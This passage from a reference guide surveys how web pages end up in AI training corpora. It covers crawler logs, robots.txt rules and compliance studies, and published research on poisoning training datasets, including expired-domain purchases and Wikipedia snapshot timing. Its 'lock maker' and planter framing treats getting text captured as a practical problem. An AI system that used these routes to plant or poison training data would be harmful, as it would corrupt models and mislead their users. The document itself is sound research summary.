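In an earlier study, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) avoided the problem of discovery by looking for places that dataset builders were already certain to visit. The study appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024, and a lot of later research on poisoning builds on it.

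Their first attack concerned image datasets, which often consist of a list of image addresses and captions. Users download the images from the original sites, perhaps when the list is years old. By then some domains have expired, and whoever buys them can serve different images. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets with hundreds of millions of images each. They bought a few domains from each of ten datasets, served only error messages, and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

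The second attack concerned Wikipedia, whose volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly. Many training sets use copies of the encyclopedia made on a published schedule, and a bad edit that is live when an article is copied stays in that copy even if volunteers later undo it. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, but estimated from past edits and reversions that someone could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles this way, before allowing for bans and limits on editing.

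In the lock page's terms, both attacks set the probability of discovery and selection to 1, because the list or the schedule is public. The planter only has to put content where it will be collected. Common Crawl's fetch list is private, so a planter cannot be sure that a monthly snapshot will include a given page.

In an appendix, Carlini and colleagues argued that someone could get new pages into Common Crawl by buying an expired domain that had appeared in earlier snapshots. They expected the crawler to return to the domain and follow links from it to any number of new pages. For ethical reasons, they didn't try this. Their argument fits what Nagel later said about links and known addresses, but they were too confident. The appendix describes each snapshot as a complete re-crawl of the internet, whereas Common Crawl describes every monthly crawl as a sample, so an old domain is more likely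 to be crawled than a new one but isn't certain to be.

The appendix has some evidence that the advantage fades. One of the domains Carlini and colleagues had bought accounted for more than 90% of the responses that Common Crawl recorded from all of them, while Common Crawl rarely visited others over three years. They suspected that Common Crawl gives lower priority to domains that fail in several crawls in a row, which would match the penalty for missing pages in Nagel's scoring formula. However, their domains returned errors on purpose, so the results can't show what would have happened to a domain with working pages.

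They also pointed out that filters remove a lot of planted text but, by shrinking the corpus, make whatever survives a larger share of it. A megabyte of text would be 2.5 billionths of a Common Crawl snapshot. If it survived into CC-100, a multilingual corpus made from Common Crawl, it could be about 12 millionths of the English part, or 9.1% of the part in Oromo, a language spoken mainly in Ethiopia.

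Some of this has since changed. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the datasets' maintainers, six of the ten datasets added cryptographic hashes, which show whether an image has changed since the list was compiled. The most popular download tool added an option to check them. The check also rejects images with harmless changes, such as resizing, because these alter the hash too. In one dataset, 2.9 million images were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Three newer datasets were released without hashes even after the warning. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the second problem. The paper proposed addressing it by copying articles in random order or holding each copy back until editors have had time to review it.

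Neither remedy works for Common Crawl, because an archive of the whole web has no trusted originals to check hashes against and no one to review changes during a delay.

### Why nobody has counted captures directly

The obvious way to measure capture is to put harmless marked pages online, randomly assign them to different conditions, and count how many end up in the archive. No published study appears to have done this. Two similar studies instead measured what chatbots find when they search the web.

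In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) registered 20 new domains and filled them with invented people and companies. Each visiting program saw different details, such as a different home town, so that a chatbot repeating a detail would reveal which program had supplied it. The researchers submitted the sites to search engines, linked to them from four other sites, and waited two months. They then questioned 22 chatbots, and 18 returned details from the sites. The researchers didn't check Common Crawl, and they leave crawling for training data to future work.

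In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) published 56 pages of invented claims on subjects with almost no other coverage. They put 20 on a domain more than six years old, 21 on new sites that they submitted to Google, and 15 on new sites that nobody submitted or linked to. Chatbots used, cited or listed the pages in 31% of tests overall, and in 42.3% of tests for the first two groups. If the researchers tested every page equally often, chatbots almost never used, cited or listed pages in the third group. Search engines differ from CCBot, but this is the best experimental evidence so far that discovery can be decisive for a new page.

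Ethics is one reason for the gap, because a capture experiment succeeds only if its test pages enter a permanent archive that other people train on. He and Govindan needed machine-generated websites to test their detector, and kept them unlinked and out of search engines so that they would not enter Common Crawl or a training corpus. Graf and colleagues ruled out posting real comments because doing so might harm users or systems.

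AI companies don't publish what their crawlers fetch or store, as Zhang and colleagues note, so an outsider can count captures only in Common Crawl. Only 58% of all Common Crawl captures yield at least 500 characters of text, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), so an experiment should count usable text separately from index entries.

The required sample size may be another obstacle. Pages on the same site tend to be captured or missed together, so the number of separate domains matters more than the number of pages. If none of 20 domains appeared in a snapshot, the true capture rate could still be as high as 14%. If the rate is about 4%, a hundred domains would yield about four captures, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1.6% to 9.8%. Testing a single condition on a thousand domains would narrow that range to between 3% and 5.4%.

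### What a direct test would involve

A researcher would write the pages first and then assign them to groups at random, so that differences in content aren't confused with differences in visibility. One group would have no incoming links, and the others would have a sitemap, a link from an obscure site, or a link from a well-connected one. Each page would contain an invented word that appears nowhere else, and the researcher would look up every address in each monthly index for at least a year. The server logs would show whether CCBot had requested a page that is missing from the archive, which would distinguish pages that were never selected from pages that failed to download.

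Comments need a different design, because posting them on other people's sites without permission would be spam. Site owners who agreed to take part could host labelled comments under randomly chosen articles and delete them after a random number of days, which would measure r directly. An easier method requires no planting. Many existing comments are dated, so a researcher could take those posted shortly before a crawl and check how many are in the stored copies. This would overestimate r, because it would miss comments that moderators had already deleted.

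The content has to be harmless even if a model learns it. Guerra's team had colleagues vet every invented claim and discarded one that promoted a fake medical regimen. Seiden's team checked that their fictional people didn't resemble real ones. The text for a capture test could be even blander, with no false claims about the world, no instructions to AI systems, and no phrase repeated across pages that could act as a trigger. The researcher would also have to keep paying for the domains after the study ended, or someone else could buy them along with their place in Common Crawl's database. Publishing the full list of addresses after the count would let developers remove the pages from their training data.

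## What server logs show about GPTBot and other company crawlers

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta don't publish what their crawlers collect, so outsiders have to study these crawlers through the logs of the sites they visit. A web server can record every request it receives. Each log entry typically gives the time, the page requested, the IP address the request came from, a code for the server's response, and the user agent, which is the name the visiting program gives for itself.

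The lock maker would want to learn from such logs how a company's crawler discovers a site, how many of its pages the crawler fetches, how soon it first arrives, and how often it returns. Published analyses cover billions of log entries but leave these questions almost entirely open, because they count requests and don't follow individual pages.

### What the companies disclose

OpenAI publishes GPTBot's IP addresses, so a site owner can check whether a visitor identifying itself as GPTBot is genuine. GPTBot may add a marker to its user agent when it fetches a robots.txt file, which helps owners count those requests separately from page requests. OpenAI discloses nothing about how GPTBot finds URLs, how it selects which ones to fetch or when it returns to a page.

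Anthropic also publishes its crawlers' IP addresses. It says that ClaudeBot tries not to crawl any one domain too fast and supports "Crawl-delay", a line in robots.txt that asks a crawler to wait a set number of seconds between requests. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it selects or revisits pages either.

Meta uses Meta-ExternalAgent both to train models and to index content for its products, so site owners can't tell which purpose a visit served. According to PPC Land's *meta externalagent*, Meta publishes no file of crawler IP addresses, and site owners have to look up whether a visitor's address belongs to Meta's network. Another Meta crawler, FacebookExternalHit, fetches a page when someone shares a link to it on Facebook, Instagram or Messenger. Meta therefore learns the addresses of shared pages, but it doesn't say whether it passes them to Meta-ExternalAgent. Like the other two companies,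 Meta doesn't explain how its training crawler selects or revisits pages.

Google has no separate crawler for training data. Site owners can name Google-Extended in robots.txt to control whether Google trains on their pages, but Google fetches the pages with its ordinary crawlers, such as Googlebot. When Google moved its crawler documentation in November 2025, it explained that Search, Gemini, Shopping and other products share its crawling system. Google presumably doesn't need to discover a page again to train on it. A site owner who sees Googlebot in a log can't tell whether it came for search or for AI (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear of Cloudflare, *Content Independence Day, one year on*, 2026).

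Smaller developers often disclose less. According to *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025), Amazon may train models on what Amazonbot collects, and Cohere has not documented the training crawler that observers attribute to it. None of these companies has published anything like Nagel's account of Common Crawl's fetch list.

### A test server and a memory test

In *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance* (2025), Cui, Zha and colleagues studied 18 bots connected with language models and found no official specification for four of them, including ByteDance's Bytespider. Most of their study concerns the robots.txt files of 582,281 popular domains, which contain site owners' requests to crawlers, but two of their experiments concern how the bots and models behave.

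In March 2025 the researchers set up a web server and told ChatGPT to open a page on it. The server logged ChatGPT-User requesting robots.txt and then the page within the same second. The design is sound for the researchers' purpose, which was to test whether ChatGPT-User obeys robots.txt. But ChatGPT-User isn't a training crawler, and the researchers supplied the address, so the log is not evidence of how GPTBot would discover a site or when it would return. When they used a research feature of Google's Gemini, the server recorded a visitor identified only as "Google", a name missing from Google's list of crawlers.

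The other experiment tested whether models had memorised text from sites that refuse AI crawlers. The researchers took 2,622 distinctive sentences from such sites, gave a model the sentence before each one, and asked it to produce the next. They counted an output as a success if it scored at least 0.83 out of 1 on ROUGE-L, which measures how many of the same words appear in the same order.

The researchers tested four commercial models, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Cohere, on 1,796 of the sentences each. The results for the individual models add up to 305 successes, or 4% of attempts, although the paper's text gives 382. Even the lower number probably overstates how much the models had memorized, because the prompt listed words from the correct answer and told the model to use them. A model given a sentence's words can often guess much of their order. The researchers describe a validation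 on an open model in which no sentence from outside the training data reached the threshold, but they used a different procedure for it.

More basically, the lock maker can't tell from a memorised sentence who collected it. The 1,796 sentences date from before May 2023, and OpenAI announced GPTBot that August. GPT-2, released in 2019, four years before GPTBot existed, reproduced 12 sentences from an older set. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that text can also reach a developer through data brokers and licensing deals.

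More recent academic work has studied live visits rather than training crawlers. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) measures in detail the requests that reach the server and how long a service keeps its copy of a page, but only for agents that fetch pages to answer a user's question.

### Traffic across Cloudflare's network

Cloudflare sees requests to more than 20% of the web. By its count, GPTBot's share of requests from AI crawlers rose from 5% in May 2024 to 30% in May 2025, the largest share of any AI crawler. Over the same period, ClaudeBot fell from 27% to 21%, and Bytespider, the previous leader, fell from 42% to 7%. Meta-ExternalAgent, which had not been in the top five, reached 19%.

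GPTBot's requests roughly quadrupled, but its share rose more, about sixfold, because Bytespider's requests fell by 85%. The share also depends on which other programs Cloudflare includes.

| Requests counted | Period | GPTBot's share |
|---|---|---|
| AI crawlers only | May 2024 | 5% |
| AI crawlers only | May 2025 | 30% |
| AI and search crawlers | May 2024 | 2.2% |
| AI and search crawlers | May 2025 | 7.7% |
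| Verified bots of all kinds | January to early December 2025 | about 7.5% |

For the first four rows, Cloudflare identified crawlers by the names in their user agents. The last row comes from Cloudflare's annual review (2025), which counts only bots that have proved their identity through their IP address or a cryptographic signature. GPTBot was the second most active of these after Googlebot, which generated over 28% of the traffic, so impostors using GPTBot's name can't explain its high rank.

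The review also shows that crawling varied over the year. GPTBot's activity swung widely, peaked in June and ended November only slightly above its January level. ClaudeBot's activity doubled in the first half of 2025, then fell back to about 10% above where it started. A page may be more likely to get an early visit if it goes online in a busy month, but site owners can't know in advance which months will be busy.

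Most figures for 2026 group crawler requests by purpose, not by individual crawler. Weiss and colleagues report that 52% of crawler requests in June 2026 were for AI training, up from 22% in spring 2025, and that another 36% came from crawlers with mixed purposes, such as Googlebot. An earlier Cloudflare analysis put training at 79% in July 2025, but that figure is not directly comparable with the 52% because, according to *terms.txt* (2026), it covered only AI crawlers, while the 52% covered a broader group.

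Cloudflare also recategorised the data twice within three months, according to TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026*, and the training share for the same period in June went from 52.3% to 45.9% and back to 51.2%. A change of a few points in this series therefore means little. The only 2026 share for GPTBot itself comes from *Cloudflare Radar Special Report*, an anonymous compilation of Cloudflare's data, which gives 17.0% of crawler traffic in the first quarter, behind Googlebot at 23.7% and ahead of ClaudeBot at 14.4%.

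### How many pages GPTBot reaches

The lock maker can't judge how likely a visit is from a crawler's share of requests, since a crawler can make a million requests by fetching a million pages once or a thousand pages a thousand times. For October and November 2025, Cloudflare counted unique pages instead. Googlebot successfully fetched 11.6% of those in Cloudflare's sample and GPTBot fetched 3.6%, according to Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Report*.

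The 3.6% is the nearest thing to a published capture rate for a company crawler. It measures something different from the rough 4% estimated earlier for new addresses in a Common Crawl snapshot, because it includes pages that GPTBot had found years before. It probably leaves out pages that nobody requested in those two months, since Cloudflare has no record of them, and including them would lower the percentage. It also covers only Cloudflare's customers, some of whom block GPTBot.

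Suppose GPTBot kept up the same rate for a year, or six two-month periods, and the set of pages didn't change. It would have reached between 3.6% of the pages, if it returned to the same ones every time, and 21.6% (6 × 3.6%), if it never repeated a page. Narrowing that range would require knowing how often GPTBot returns to pages it has already fetched, which neither OpenAI nor Cloudflare has published.

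### Logs from large companies' sites

Search-marketing firms have the other big collections of logs. Long (2026), in *OpenAI Has Tripled Their Crawl of the Web*, analysed about 7 billion log entries for GPTBot, OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User, which the software company Botify had gathered from its clients between November 2024 and March 2026. Those clients include some very large retailers, publishers and travel companies, whose sites have maintenance staff and many incoming links.

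GPTBot's activity on these sites rose to 2.9 times its earlier level after OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025. In the most recent month, GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot together made 887 million requests, while Googlebot made 18.2 billion. The OpenAI crawlers' requests were 4.9% of Googlebot's total (Long gives 4%), up from 1.4% a year earlier.

Long doesn't mention using a fixed group of clients, so some of the growth may have come from new ones. Cloudflare found that AI and search crawling grew by 18% in a year for a fixed group of customers, but by 48% when it included new customers. New clients would affect the 2.9 figure more than the comparison with Google, because they add Googlebot requests too.

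seoClarity, another firm in the same business, examined 308.6 million requests from OpenAI's bots to large companies' sites between February and June 2026. On the typical site, GPTBot got a successful response only 71% of the time, compared with 95% for ChatGPT-User, probably because many owners restrict the training crawler. Anyone who counts GPTBot's requests as fetched pages will therefore count too many.

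GPTBot's requests across all the sites rose by about a third after 5 May, when OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default model in ChatGPT. On the typical site, the number of different addresses GPTBot crawled each day rose by 40% between April and May. GPTBot may have been reaching new pages, or it may have been spreading its visits over more of the pages it had already found. seoClarity acknowledges that its counts can't distinguish the two.

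### Different sites, different rankings

On Botify's client sites, Googlebot makes about 20 times as many requests as OpenAI's two automatic crawlers combined. The balance is reversed on MissedTakes, a small site that grades the predictions of sports and politics pundits. Its *AI crawler traffic statistics* reports 260,536 requests from AI crawlers in the 30 days to 14 October 2026, including 113,423 from OpenAI's OAI-SearchBot, and 7,233 from Googlebot.

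Other samples differ on which AI company is the most active, so a ranking from one network should not be applied to the whole web. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that DataDome, which sells protection against bots, attributed about half of AI bot traffic in the third quarter of 2026 to Meta. On the more than 5,000 sites in Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index*, ClaudeBot makes 3.2% of bot visits and ranks above GPTBot. Those sites have all installed Known Agents' tracking tool, and Known Agents' own bot makes 5.5% of the visits, more than ClaudeBot or GPTBot.

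Small sites can also attract a lot of crawling. The Community Science Institute, which tests water quality around Ithaca, New York, had so many automated visitors that its site slowed down for people. *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip* (2025) estimates that AI crawlers and other bots made 80–95% of the requests over 20 days. The estimate is based on the mechanical timing of the visits rather than verified names, so it can't be broken down by company. It suggests that obscurity alone won't keep crawlers away once they know a site exists. However, the institute's site was established and full of public data, which the lock maker's site would not be.

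### The four questions

The table sets out what each source offers on the lock maker's questions about training crawlers.

| Source | How they discover pages | How deep they go | Time to first visit | How often they return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta | not disclosed | not disclosed | not disclosed | not disclosed |
| Cui and colleagues | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |
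| Cloudflare | no data | share of pages reached across the network, but not per site | no data | no data |
| Long | no data | no data | no data | no data |
| seoClarity | no data | change in addresses crawled per day | no data | no data |

The logs themselves could answer three of the four. Suppose the lock maker publishes all ten pages on 1 March and the log then records these visits from GPTBot:

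| Date | Page requested |
|---|---|
| 20 March | robots.txt |
| 20 March | home page |
| 21 March | lock review |
| 18 May | home page |

GPTBot first visited 19 days after the site went online. By 18 May it had fetched two of the ten pages, and it had returned to the home page after 59 days. Botify and seoClarity could calculate the delay before the first visit for millions of pages if they knew when each one went online.

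GPTBot fetched two of the ten pages, one after 19 days and the other after 20. The other eight had been online for 78 days without a visit. The 19.5-day average for the visited pages therefore understates how long GPTBot takes to find a new page.

It is harder to tell from a log how a crawler found a page, because crawlers don't usually report where they got the address. A request for the sitemap just before a request for the page would suggest that the crawler found the address there. Firmer evidence would need an experiment like the one sketched earlier for CCBot. Fox (2026), in *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers*, reports that AI companies' crawlers don't request a plain-text "markdown" version of a page in place of the HTML, but that some fetch such files when a page links to them. That fits ordinary link-following, but doesn't show how a crawler first discovers a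 site.

### Marketing explanations

The firms that publish these logs also advise companies on how to appear in chatbots' answers, and they are often quick to explain what they count. According to Long, OAI-SearchBot made 0.95 requests for each one from GPTBot before GPT-5, and 1.14 afterwards. Long concludes that OpenAI now spends more time searching than training. That doesn't follow from the measured ratio, because OpenAI may use one crawl for both purposes, so the crawler's name in the log doesn't show how OpenAI used the page.

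Long also describes some industries, including healthcare and retail, as more "training-focused" because GPTBot was more active on their sites relative to another OpenAI crawler. This might encourage the lock maker. But the comparison covers only sites that both crawlers already visit, so we can't infer from it whether GPTBot is more likely to discover a new shop than a new newspaper.

seoClarity advises companies to prepare for a surge in crawling whenever OpenAI changes ChatGPT's default model. It bases this on one surge after one change, plus the absence of a surge when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to paying users two weeks earlier. The firm suggests that OpenAI refreshes its data when a model reaches everyone. That might explain more activity from a search crawler, but a model that is already in use has finished its pretraining, so GPTBot's visits in May can't have supplied the pretraining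 data for that model. They may have been for a later one, and the timing may be a coincidence.

### From a log entry to a training corpus

Any program can call itself GPTBot, since the user agent is text that the visitor sends. Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare*, describes a site whose largest "AI crawler" was a program looking for login credentials under a nonprofit's name. seoClarity identified OpenAI's bots by user agent alone, and Long doesn't describe any identity check. A site owner can expose most impostors by comparing a visitor's IP address with the lists that OpenAI and Anthropic publish. But this check can't identify a company's crawler that visits under another name from an unlisted address.

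A genuine, successful GPTBot request shows only that the server sent the page. OpenAI may not have stored it, or may have discarded it later. According to PPC Land, OpenAI said when it introduced GPTBot in 2023 that it filters out paywalled sources, sources known to gather personal information, and text that violates its policies. OpenAI has not disclosed how much those filters remove, or what quality filtering or deduplication, if any, follows.

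If CCBot appears in the log, the site owner can check whether Common Crawl's stored copy contains the text. A researcher can then look for the same capture in an open corpus, as Zhang and colleagues did with FineWeb. Outsiders cannot see the equivalent records for GPTBot.

The lock maker could wait for OpenAI's next model and ask it about the lock with web search turned off. A correct answer would be good evidence that the text was in the training data, but not that GPTBot had collected it. A wrong answer would prove very little, because models seldom memorise something they have seen once or twice. The text could also be in the training data even if GPTBot never appeared in the log, since OpenAI could have received it through OAI-SearchBot, a data broker or Common Crawl.

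## How sites refuse crawlers, and whether crawlers obey

A rule in robots.txt is only a request, but a server or CDN can block any crawler it recognises. A forum where someone else plants text about the lock may use both, sometimes because its hosting company made the choice.

### A short robots.txt file

Suppose a cycling forum publishes this file:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /members/

User-agent: GPTBot
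Disallow: /
Allow: /reviews/

User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /classifieds/
```

*Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022), better known as RFC 9309, defines how a crawler should read a site's robots.txt file. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published it 28 years after Koster devised the convention.

Each block of lines is a group that names a crawler and lists the paths it may or may not fetch. The asterisk covers every crawler without a group of its own. If two rules match the same address, the longer one applies, so GPTBot may fetch the reviews even though "Disallow: /" blocks it from the rest of the site.

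| Crawler | /members/ | /reviews/ | /classifieds/ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot, which has no group | no | yes | yes |
| GPTBot | no | yes | no |
| CCBot | yes | yes | no |

The forum's owner probably didn't mean to let CCBot into the members' pages. But a crawler with its own group follows only that group, so the general rule doesn't apply to CCBot. To keep it out of the whole site, the owner would have to write "Disallow: /" under CCBot's name. Healthline does this for CCBot and GPTBot, according to *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, while Vimeo closes its site to GPTBot except for a few sections such as its blog.

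All three crawlers may therefore fetch a comment about the lock posted in a review thread, but only ClaudeBot may fetch the same comment in the classifieds. Robots.txt rules apply to whole addresses, so a magazine can use them to close its forum, but not to close the comments under an article while leaving the article open. The rules also apply to only one host, so a subdomain needs its own file (specification.website, *robots.txt for AI crawlers*).

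### When the file is missing or unreachable

A crawler requests robots.txt before it requests pages, and what it may do next depends on the server's response:

| Response to the request for robots.txt | What RFC 9309 allows |
|---|---|
| The file | the crawler must follow every rule it can parse |
| An error from 400 to 499, such as "not found" or "forbidden" | the crawler may fetch anything on the site |
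| An error from 500 to 599, or a network failure | the crawler must treat the whole site as closed |

The lock maker doesn't need a robots.txt file, because a site without one is open to crawlers. But in July 2025, 94% of the 12.9 million sites surveyed by the HTTP Archive, a project that records how websites are built, served a file with at least one rule.

Under the standard, a crawler may fetch everything on a site if the server returns a "forbidden" error for robots.txt. If a fault makes the server return a 500 error instead, the crawler must treat the whole site as closed, even if the owner wants every crawler to visit. If the fault lasts a long time, such as 30 days, the crawler may start treating the file as missing or keep using an old copy. A fault during CCBot's two-week crawl could therefore keep the lock site out of that month's snapshot.

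Crawlers may normally reuse a copy of robots.txt for up to 24 hours, so a new rule can take a day to have an effect. Koster and colleagues also warn that the rules are "not a form of access authorization" and that listing a private path in robots.txt reveals the path to anyone who reads the file.

### Refusal by a server or CDN

A server or CDN can enforce a refusal by checking each visitor's user agent or IP address and sending the ones it refuses an error, usually 403 ("forbidden"), instead of the page. Fox recommends this for blocking programs that fetch pages on a chatbot user's behalf, because most of them ignore robots.txt.

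Blocking a crawler depends on identifying it correctly. A rule that blocks any request with "GPTBot" in its user agent will stop the real GPTBot and impostors using its name, but not a crawler that identifies itself as an ordinary browser. To catch that crawler, a site has to use other clues, such as its network or the timing of its requests, and a wrong guess blocks a human reader.

Enforced refusals don't appear in robots.txt, so a site may block a crawler that its robots.txt allows. Mohanadasan built a tool to automate Common Crawl's audit, and it checks for such blocks by requesting a home page as a browser, as CCBot and as a control bot. If only the CCBot request fails, a firewall is probably blocking that name. The test can still miss a block, or report one that doesn't exist, because the requests don't come from CCBot's own IP addresses. Common Crawl's separate store of error responses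 would be better evidence, since it records what servers sent to the real crawler.

### Sites closed without their owners' decision

Since 1 July 2025, Cloudflare has blocked AI crawlers on every new domain by default unless the owner turns the block off, according to Mohanadasan. Given Cloudflare's share of the web, this default could keep AI crawlers out of many new sites.

Cloudflare also supplies a managed robots.txt file with rules against AI crawlers. According to Mohanadasan, it reached another 3.8 million domains whose owners had never written a robots.txt file. This figure doesn't show how many owners wanted the rules, because some may have deliberately chosen the managed file instead of writing one.

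Other companies make similar choices for their customers. The website host Squarespace has its own recognisable set of AI rules, and some advertising plugins add blocklists. Fox adds that a company's legal or product team may have set up a block without telling whoever runs the website.

According to Fox, Cloudflare's "Block" option for AI training also stops Googlebot, Bingbot and Applebot from crawling a site for search, which the owner may not intend. An owner who wants to refuse training but stay in search results has to choose "Disallow AI Training" instead.

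Mohanadasan believes that a block on CCBot is now as likely to be a platform's default as the site owner's decision, but gives no count to support this. Researchers can check using Common Crawl's archive, which stores the robots.txt files that CCBot reads. They can find the month a block first appeared and compare its wording with known templates. If a block appeared in the same month the site moved to Cloudflare, and uses Cloudflare's wording, it was probably a default.

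### The Duke experiment

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested whether scrapers obeyed robots.txt on a busy website at Duke University. They began with the site's usual robots.txt file, which closed only three minor paths, then tried three stricter versions. They kept each of the four files in place for two weeks in early 2025.

The first new version set a 30-second delay between requests for all crawlers. The second barred crawlers from everything except one folder, and the third barred them from the whole site. The second and third versions exempted eight crawlers, including Googlebot and Bingbot, at the university's request. None of the files named GPTBot or ClaudeBot, so the general rule applied to them.

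The researchers measured compliance with the first version as the share of gaps between requests that lasted at least 30 seconds. For the second, they used the share of requests for the open folder or robots.txt. For the third, they counted only requests for robots.txt as compliant.

| Crawler | 30-second delay | One folder open | Whole site closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | 63% | 31% | 100% |
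| ClaudeBot | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| Amazonbot | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Applebot | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| Bytespider | 40% | 0% | 3% |
| Headless Chrome | 4% | 28% | 1% |

The last column matters most for planted pages, because "Disallow: /" is the usual way to refuse a training crawler. During the two weeks when the site used this rule, GPTBot and ClaudeBot requested only robots.txt. Bytespider read the file but kept fetching pages. OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to obey robots.txt, but ByteDance never had.

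Liu, Luo and colleagues found the same division in a smaller 2024 study, which Kim and colleagues cite. Seven AI crawlers visited their test site. The six whose operators had promised to obey robots.txt did so, but the seventh, Bytespider, did not.

GPTBot's 31% is harder to explain. Nearly 70% of its requests in the second test were for pages that the file had closed, yet two weeks later it obeyed a complete ban. Impostors are an unlikely cause, since 99.8% of the traffic under GPTBot's name came from Microsoft's network. GPTBot may have been slow to reread the file. Because the researchers pooled each two-week period, a burst of requests before it reread the file would lower its score for the whole period. A daily breakdown would test this explanation. Without one, the result is a reason to doubt that GPTBot reliably obeys rules that close only part of a site.

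Applebot was probably following Apple's stated policy, despite its 4%. According to Apple's documentation, Applebot follows the rules for Googlebot if a file names Googlebot but not Applebot. Googlebot was exempt in this experiment, so Applebot could fetch nearly everything without breaking that policy. Its behaviour barely changed when the site closed.

Headless Chrome is a browser that runs without a window, and anyone can use it to collect pages. Its score therefore covers many unknown operators, most of whom evidently ignored the file.

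Kim and colleagues conclude that crawlers are less likely to comply with stricter rules. Average compliance was 62% for the delay, 31% for the single folder and 26% for the closed site. These averages aren't directly comparable, because many crawlers already left 30 seconds between requests before the delay was introduced, and a crawler that made only one request counted as fully compliant with it. ClaudeBot's score on the delay test did not differ significantly from its score under the old file, although Anthropic says that ClaudeBot supports such delays. On the closed site, a crawler could comply, even by accident, only by leaving the pages alone.

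The files were also tested in a fixed order on a single site, so a change in a crawler's general activity could be mistaken for a response to a new rule. This is a small concern for GPTBot and ClaudeBot, whose page requests stopped completely, but a larger one when interpreting the scores in the middle of the table.

### Crawlers that seldom read the file

A crawler has to read a site's rules to obey them, but 15 of the 47 crawlers in the test with the whole site closed never requested robots.txt. Kim and colleagues also watched traffic to 36 of the university's sites for 40 days and examined how often crawlers reread robots.txt on three of them. Fewer than 40% of the AI assistants and AI search crawlers reread the file at least once every week.

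This measure is harsh, because a crawler that fetched nothing from the sites for a week still failed. It also provides little evidence about training crawlers, which the researchers put in a separate category. Even so, a site owner who adds a rule after unwanted visits may wait much longer than the standard's 24 hours to see an effect.

The researchers found some impostors. They flagged 18 crawler names for small amounts of traffic from unexpected networks, usually fewer than five visits per network. The university's defences may have blocked other impostors before their visits were logged.

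Operators can also change their policies, so results from early 2025 may no longer hold for every crawler. In these tests ChatGPT-User did not crawl the closed site, and Cui and colleagues saw it request robots.txt before a page in the same spring. By October 2026, however, Fox was warning that most programs of this kind ignore the file.

### Does CCBot obey?

Kim and colleagues don't report results for CCBot, but its behaviour is easier to check than any company crawler's because Common Crawl's archive is public. If CCBot captured pages from a site whose robots.txt barred it, the index would list those pages and the stored copy of robots.txt would show the rule.

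The BBC's robots.txt bars CCBot from the whole site, and the July 2026 snapshot has only three records from bbc.com, according to Mohanadasan, who describes CCBot as reading the refusal and leaving. The site has too many pages and incoming links for low crawl priority to explain so few records. One site doesn't prove a general rule, but a researcher could repeat the check on thousands of sites without sending them any requests.

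### A shared opt-out from training

A site owner who wants to refuse all AI training currently has to list every company's crawler by name and keep the list up to date. On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI said they would honour a single signal instead. Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, wrote the signal's specification. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun to implement it too.

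The owner writes an ordinary robots.txt group but puts a purpose where the crawler's name would be:

```
User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /reviews/
```

This states a preference against training on anything except the reviews. A site can express a preference about training through this signal only by adding the new group. The general group, marked with an asterisk, doesn't count, even if it blocks all crawlers.

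Nobody honours the signal yet. Microsoft will start on 1 February 2027, and Google aims for early 2027. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* says the company expects to begin "in the coming months" and will keep its existing crawler controls. Anthropic hasn't given a date.

The signal covers how a company uses a page after fetching it. Sasson (2026) explains in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that a training crawler can respect the preference and still request the page. In the chain of probabilities at the start of this reference, the signal leaves the chance of capture unchanged and reduces the chance of use in training, to zero if the company honours it. A GPTBot visit in a server log will therefore be even weaker evidence that OpenAI trained on a page that carries the signal.

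The companies differ on what else the signal covers. Google will treat the signal as a refusal of Google-Extended, unless the site already has a rule for that name. Google-Extended also controls whether Gemini can use a page to answer questions, so a site that refuses training at Google refuses that use too. Microsoft has a separate setting for that use.

Some site owners now refuse AI training with page tags called NoArchive and NoCache. Microsoft will stop accepting these tags as an opt-out on 1 March 2027, so sites whose owners don't hear about the change will become open to training by default.

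Kelley's specification has no official standing. An IETF working group on AI preferences has been developing its own definitions in a draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), and the new signal borrows the draft's definition of training. In *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, Cooper (2026) argues that adoption by four such large companies could make the signal a standard in practice, whatever the working group decides. Cooper also notes that most of the largest American and European model developers have signed an EU code of practice that commits them to respect machine-readable preferences.

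Common Crawl isn't one of the four companies. Its crawler, CCBot, can capture pages from a site that has opted out of training, unless Common Crawl adopts the signal or the site also has a rule against CCBot. Anyone who builds a corpus from the archive could choose to remove those pages by checking the stored robots.txt files.

### Refusals and planted text

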